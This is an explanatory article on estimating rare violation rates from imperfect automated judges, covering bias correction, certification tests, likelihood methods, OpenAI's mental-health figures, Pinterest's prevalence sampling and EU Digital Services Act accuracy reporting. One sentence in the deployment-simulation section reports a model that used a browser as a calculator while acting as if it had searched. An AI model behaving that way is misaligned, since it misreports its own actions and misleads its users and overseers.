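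The method assumes that the human labels are correct, or that people have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. It also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and that its error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the outputs being evaluated.

Suppose a developer uses the audit by Zhou and colleagues as a calibration set. The judge's sensitivity is 14/15 and its specificity is 164/170. The developer then runs the judge on 10,000 outputs from a new model, of which 1% are unsafe. The judge would flag about 4.4% of the outputs. Correcting for the judge's errors would give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' method would run from 0 to 3.8%.

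The judge's 10,000 labels would give a less precise estimate of the new model's violation rate than 185 human labels. If people labelled 185 random outputs from the new model, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points. The corrected judge estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, almost all of it from uncertainty about the judge's specificity.

The general condition follows from the variance formula. Let p be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. If the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under evaluation and the judge labels a very large number of them, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only if

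(1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp) + p × Se(1 − Se) < p(1 − p) × (Se + Sp − 1)²

When p is small, this roughly requires the judge's false alarm rate to be lower than the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and the sensitivity in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.8%, but it is 3.5%. On a red-team set where half the outputs are unsafe, the same judge would make the corrected estimate about as precise as one from four times as many human labels.

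Lee and colleagues also propose a way to choose which outputs people label. The developer first estimates the judge's error rates roughly from a pilot with, for example, ten safe and ten unsafe outputs, then divides the remaining human labels between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible. When violations are rare, nearly all the labels should go to safe outputs. In the example above, minimising the variance would require about 73 safe outputs for every unsafe one. This split is best for estimating the violation rate, but the developer would learn very little about the judge's sensitivity.

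Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that does not estimate the two error rates separately. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample to the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, the difference is 8.1% − 10.8%, or −2.7 percentage points. Adding this to the new model's 4.4% would give about 1.7% instead of 1%, because the difference depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Lee and colleagues argue that their method stays unbiased when the calibration set and the evaluation have different shares of unsafe outputs, while existing alternatives can become biased. This advantage holds when only the share of unsafe outputs changes and the mix of violations stays the same.

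### Testing whether a model is below a limit

A developer may only need to know whether a model's violation rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test starts by assuming that the rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge flags few enough outputs to reject that assumption.

For a limit L, the test first calculates the rate at which the judge would flag outputs from a model exactly at the limit:

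a = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × L

It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If u unsafe and s safe outputs were used to estimate the error rates, and the judge labels n outputs, the threshold for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model is

threshold = a − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n + L² × Se(1 − Se)/u + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s]

The test relies on the same assumptions as the bias-corrected estimate, and also requires both the human-labelled set and the larger set to be random samples of independent outputs.

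Feng and colleagues' main example uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The test is much harder to pass at a low limit. With the error rates from Zhou and colleagues' audit and 10,000 judged outputs, a model would be certified as under 1% unsafe only if the judge flagged less than about 2.1% of them. But the judge would flag about 3.5% of outputs from a model that never produced anything unsafe, so even that model would usually fail.

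People would need to check about 1,300 safe outputs, rather than 170, to give a perfect model an even chance of passing. If people instead read 300 random outputs from the model and found no violations, they could support the same claim without a judge, assuming they made no mistakes.

The test can also be too lenient when the human-labelled set contains very few unsafe outputs. Suppose the set contains two, and the judge catches both and never raises a false alarm. The formula would use an estimated sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty, and the threshold would be about 0.84%. If the judge really misses half of all violations, a model with a violation rate of 1.5% would show a rate of about 0.75% and would probably pass. A judge this poor has a 25% chance of catching both unsafe outputs, so the risk of wrongly certifying the model would be well above 5%. The formula therefore can't control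 this risk with only two unsafe outputs, although Feng and colleagues say that their test does so in finite samples. Lee and colleagues' adjustment reduces the problem because its estimate of sensitivity is never exactly 100%.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered methods had more statistical power in their experiments, meaning that these methods certified safe models more often. They still prefer to estimate the judge's error rates explicitly because this shows what is wrong with a judge and helps a developer choose a better one.

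### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates the base rate, sensitivity and specificity together by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose the human-labelled sample contains h violations that the judge caught, x that it missed, f false alarms and c safe outputs that it labelled correctly. The judge also flags k of n outputs that nobody has checked. The quantity to maximise is

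h ln Se + x ln(1 − Se) + c ln Sp + f ln(1 − Sp) + k ln m + (n − k) ln(1 − m)

where m is the expected measured rate, p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), as before.

The method constrains the estimated base rate, p, to between 0 and 1, and the researcher may add limits on the judge's error rates from earlier tests. If none of these limits affects the result, the estimate of p is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method therefore makes the same assumptions, that the human labels are correct and the error rates are stable, and it also assumes that any added limits are true.

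When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate often falls at its lower limit of zero. If the judge from Zhou and colleagues' audit flagged 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a violation rate of −1.7%. Constrained maximum likelihood would give zero and lower the estimated false alarm rate from 3.5% to 2.0% to fit the new data. But a false alarm rate of 1.3% is also compatible with the audit, and would imply that about 0.8% of outputs were unsafe. Standard interval formulas are unreliable when an estimate is at a limit, so the researcher needs another method, such as comparing how well different violation rates fit the data.

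An assumed limit on the judge's error rate can determine the estimated violation rate. In the same example, assuming a false alarm rate of at most 1% raises the estimate from zero to about 1.1%, even though the labels are the same. A reader would need to know where the limit came from and how the estimate changes under a different one.

Maximum likelihood can also make direct use of the violations that people found. If the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of those under evaluation, the researcher can add another term:

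(h + x) ln p + (c + f) ln(1 − p)

With this term, a poor judge no longer makes the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone, at least in large samples. The judge may still add little precision. With 185 human labels, a base rate of 1% and the same judge, adding 10,000 judge labels would lower the standard error from about 0.73 to 0.66 percentage points, the same improvement as adding about 40 human labels.

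## Figures from systems in use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and how well the model responds. It covers three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The main figures for the first area and the agreement rate among the clinicians who rated responses in all three come from several different populations and judges.

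| Figure | Population | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | OpenAI's detection system |
| 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | OpenAI's detection system |
| 65% fall in non-compliant responses since August 2025 | Difficult mental health conversations in real use | Not stated |
| 92% compliance | More than 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations | A language model |
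| 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model | Difficult conversations (n = 677) | Psychiatrists and psychologists |
| 71–77% agreement | Responses that more than one clinician rated | Clinicians, compared with each other |

The 0.07% and 0.01% describe what users write. A message with signs of psychosis is not a violation, and the model may answer it well. The 8% failure rate comes from the hard tests, whose conversations OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying 0.01% by 8% does not give a reliable estimate that users get 8 bad responses per million messages.

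The August version of GPT-5 scored 27% on the test that produced the 92% figure. Readers can also use the published scores to compare the tests with real use, because both sets of figures measure the change from the August version. The percentages in the middle column are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Fall in bad responses | Real use | Hard tests, scored automatically | Expert ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
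|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI's choice of test cases may explain part of the large improvement on its tests. It chose cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of conversations, and a developer builds a test from the first model's failures. The first model's original responses would score 0% and the second model's would score about 90%, although neither model is better.

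The expert ratings can't be used to determine how large the improvement was, because they use a different baseline, GPT-4o. They are also less precise than they may look, because the sample of 677 probably includes responses from every model in the comparison. The sample sizes for the three areas add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses. If half of the 677 came from GPT-4o and experts disliked 40% of those, a 39% reduction would have a 95% interval from about 23% to 51%.

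The agreement rate limits how accurate the clinicians can be, whatever the reference labels are. When two clinicians disagree about whether a response is desirable, only one of them can match the reference. Two clinicians who agree on 77% of responses can therefore average at most 88.5% accuracy, and two who agree on 71% can average at most 85.5%.

### Detecting one message in 10,000

OpenAI warns in a footnote that a detector must tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of rare conversations. Its example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimated share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000.

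Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads a million messages, of which 100 show real signs. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 others, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct, though its accuracy is still 99%. If OpenAI counted the flags from such a detector, it would report a rate of about 1%, which is a hundred times the true rate.

A second check of the flagged messages, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would cut the false alarms to about 100 and keep 81 of the 100 real cases. A third such check would leave about 73 real cases and one false alarm. Nearly all the remaining flags would be correct, but a count based on them would miss about 27 real cases. In its post, OpenAI doesn't give the detector's error rates or say whether anyone confirmed the flags, so a reader can't tell whether the 0.01% is too high or too low. OpenAI calls the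 figures initial estimates and says they may change materially as its methods develop.

False alarms can distort the share of users even more. If a detector wrongly flags 1 message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, 14 times the published figure of 0.07%. A company that counts users on the basis of a single flagged message therefore needs a false alarm rate far lower than 1 in 10,000, or a further check.

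### The automated scoring

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the automated test results in more detail. Language models graded the responses, and the "not_unsafe" score is the share that OpenAI's policies do not disallow. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. These appear to be the same results as the 27% and 92% in the announcement, which describes them as compliance with desired behaviour. The standards differ, since a cold or unhelpful reply could fall short of the desired behaviour without breaking a policy.

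The addendum does not report how often the graders agreed with clinicians. The expert ratings are not a substitute, because they compare a different pair of models and OpenAI reports them only as relative reductions. Validating the graders would require clinicians to label some of the same responses, including enough bad ones to estimate the graders' sensitivity.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a later OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares failure rates on hard test prompts with violation rates in real use for successive versions of GPT-5. For self-harm, GPT-5 failed on 5.1% of the hard prompts but produced 5.6 violations per 100,000 responses in real use, a rate about 900 times lower. The two rates sometimes moved in opposite directions from one version to the next.

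| Category and model change | Violations per 100,000 responses in real use | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0% → 0% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

Williams and colleagues propose a different kind of test called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove the last response, and have the new model write another. A grader then labels the new responses, and they use the violation rate to forecast the rate in real use. Among 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, while testing on the hard prompts did so in 7.

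This result supports the sampling method more than the labels. The same automated graders produced both the forecasts and the rates in real use, so both would omit any kind of violation that the graders consistently fail to detect. Williams and colleagues say they reused graders validated for earlier system cards, and acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect.

When violations are this rare, even a very low false alarm rate can distort the results. GPT-5.4's measured rate of self-harm violations was 3.7 per 100,000 responses, or about 26 in a sample of 700,000. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1 in 100,000 safe responses, about 7 of those 26 would be false alarms. To rule out a higher false alarm rate, people would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen safe responses and find that the grader had flagged none of them. They could learn more by reading the 26 flagged responses,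 although this would not reveal violations the grader missed.

The team also tested whether any new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, and found none. That conclusion assumes their audit would detect every new type that appears at least ten times in the sample. They support this assumption with one past example, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and describe it as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

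### Changes in later system cards

OpenAI has since reported several other mental health figures, but none directly updates the 92%. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds early measurements from users who tried the new models before general release. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard mental health tests but slightly better with these users. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the improvement because bad responses were extremely rare and the trial was small.

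OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a mental health score of 0.999. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy in long simulated conversations with difficult users. Earlier tests graded only the final response. If a model wrote 20 messages in each conversation and one of them broke the policy, it would score 0.95 even though every conversation contained a violation.

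OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses deployment simulation to forecast that disallowed mental health responses will fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of responses. Even the lower rate is twice the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI said showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, so the two figures must cover different things. The policy category also includes isolated delusions, and the grader may wrongly flag some responses. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

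By the time of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was calling the main measure on the hard tests "safe completion rate". OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change. Instead, it reruns earlier models on the current tests, so scores within each table are comparable, but the tables don't form a continuous record from October 2025.

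### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest documents its sampling much more fully, although it measures content posted by users, not model outputs. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe a system that has run every day for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy:

prevalence = views of violating items ÷ views of all items

An item seen by 10,000 people therefore counts as much as 10,000 items seen by one person each. To find rare violations efficiently, the system favours items that many people saw and that Pinterest's safety models consider risky:

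sampling weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk affect the weight, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. Items without a risk score get a typical value, such as the day's median, so new content can still enter the sample.

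The system then divides by the draw probability to remove the preference for risky and popular items:

estimate = Σ (views of sampled violating items ÷ draw probability) ÷ Σ (views of all sampled items ÷ draw probability)

When both exponents are 1, views cancel out and each draw's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the item's risk score. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Low-risk items | High-risk items | Total |
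|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Share of all views | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Draws | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Weight of each draw | 10 | 1.11 | |
| Weighted violations | 10 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Weighted draws | 5,000 | 556 | 5,556 |

The estimate is 21.1 ÷ 5,556, or 0.38%, compared with 1.1% if Pinterest ignored the weights. The one low-risk violation accounts for nearly half of the estimate, so mistakenly labelling another low-risk item as a violation would raise it to 0.56%.

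Unequal weights also reduce the information in a sample. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, it is about 610, so the 1,000 draws give about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones. Sampling by views alone would find about 4 violations instead of 11, but the estimate would be almost as precise because no single violation would have such a large weight.

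The design works better when risk scores identify most violations. In Pinterest's simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but a few draws had extreme weights, which made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. In daily use, including the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy.

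### How Pinterest checks its labels

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items. Before using the model for a policy, Pinterest tests it on a reference set labelled by policy specialists and compares the model's prevalence estimate with one from a majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the system is running, people also label a random subset of each day's sample.

Dobi and colleagues explain why this ongoing check should follow the same sampling design as the main estimate. If the model makes more mistakes on popular or risky items, a reference set collected for convenience will give the wrong error rates for views. Validation items drawn with known probabilities can be weighted like the rest of the sample.

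Pinterest's results on the reference set show how large the difference might be. For one policy, a majority vote of three language models had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained, non-specialist reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the safe items. With that false alarm rate on ordinary content, the reviewer would report a prevalence of about 2.7% even if nothing broke the policy, though the reference set probably contains many more borderline cases than ordinary content does. In the same test, the three models' F1 score was only 1.8 points below the reviewer's, but their sensitivity was 5 points lower.

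When violations are rare, false alarms affect the estimate much more than misses do. The table applies Pinterest's analysis to a million views, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are of violating content, and assumes the labeller has 90% sensitivity.

| False alarm rate | Violating views caught | Safe views flagged | Measured prevalence | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 0 | 0.09% | 0% |
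| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 53% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 92% |

With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the views labelled as violations are not violations, even though the labeller is 99.9% accurate. Missing all 1,000 violations would lower the measured rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but false alarms can raise it by far more because they come from the other 999,000 views. Pinterest therefore adjusts its instructions to the language model to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. In the second row, the measured prevalence is correct only because the misses and false alarms cancel out.

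A constant false-alarm rate also makes real changes look smaller. If the true prevalence in the third row fell by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only 24%. OpenAI's estimated 65% reduction in violations in real use could understate the improvement if some flagged responses were acceptable. It could overstate the improvement if the new model's remaining violations were subtler and the grader missed more of them.

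Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate to its own teams and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. To show that the false alarm rate was below this threshold, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 safe items without a false alarm, assuming all items are weighted equally.

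When the rate rises suddenly, the company sends the most influential flagged items to specialists before accepting the rise as real. Dobi and colleagues report that most false alarms are borderline content rather than harmless posts. The scrutiny is reasonable because false alarms push the rate up, but a company that checked rises more carefully than falls would bias its record downwards.

Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence and error rates for each policy confidential, so outsiders can check the design and its simulations but not the accuracy of the daily estimates. A developer could apply the same design to model outputs by sampling by risk score alone, since usually only one user sees each output.

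### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that precision and sensitivity should be reported together because the Act aims to balance fundamental rights. Low precision means a platform removes posts that users were entitled to publish, and low sensitivity means it leaves harmful posts up.

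Wei and colleagues used simulations to test a method for estimating sensitivity with less labelling. The method uses a classifier to divide posts into groups and samples more heavily from groups where violations are likely. They then applied it to part of Reddit. They found that the Act's wording would still allow several ways of calculating sensitivity.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A platform has a million posts, of which 1,500 break its rules. Its automated system removes 700 posts, 600 correctly and 100 by mistake. Users appeal against 50 of the removals, and the platform restores 20 of those posts.

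| Possible indicator of accuracy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts handled correctly | 999,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Removals not reversed on appeal | 680 ÷ 700 | 97% |
| Removals that were correct (precision) | 600 ÷ 700 | 86% |
| Appealed removals that the platform upheld | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| Violating posts removed (sensitivity) | 600 ÷ 1,500 | 40% |

The corresponding error rates run from 0.1% to 60%. A figure based on appeals depends on both how many mistakes the system makes and how many users appeal. Here, 80 of the 100 wrongly removed posts stay down, and the platform would count them as correct removals. If the platform made appeals harder, fewer users would appeal and the share of removals reversed on appeal would fall, even if the system made as many mistakes as before.

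Precision and sensitivity also depend on whether the platform counts posts or views. A system could remove most violating posts and still leave up the few that most people see. Both figures also depend on the reference label, because a platform that checks removals with its own reviewers measures agreement with its own reading of the rules.

The largest platforms must also report accuracy separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% in every language, a platform would need at least 29 violating posts per language, or 696 in total, and its system would have to catch all of them. Reviewers would also have to find those posts independently of the system, which is hardest in languages with few users.
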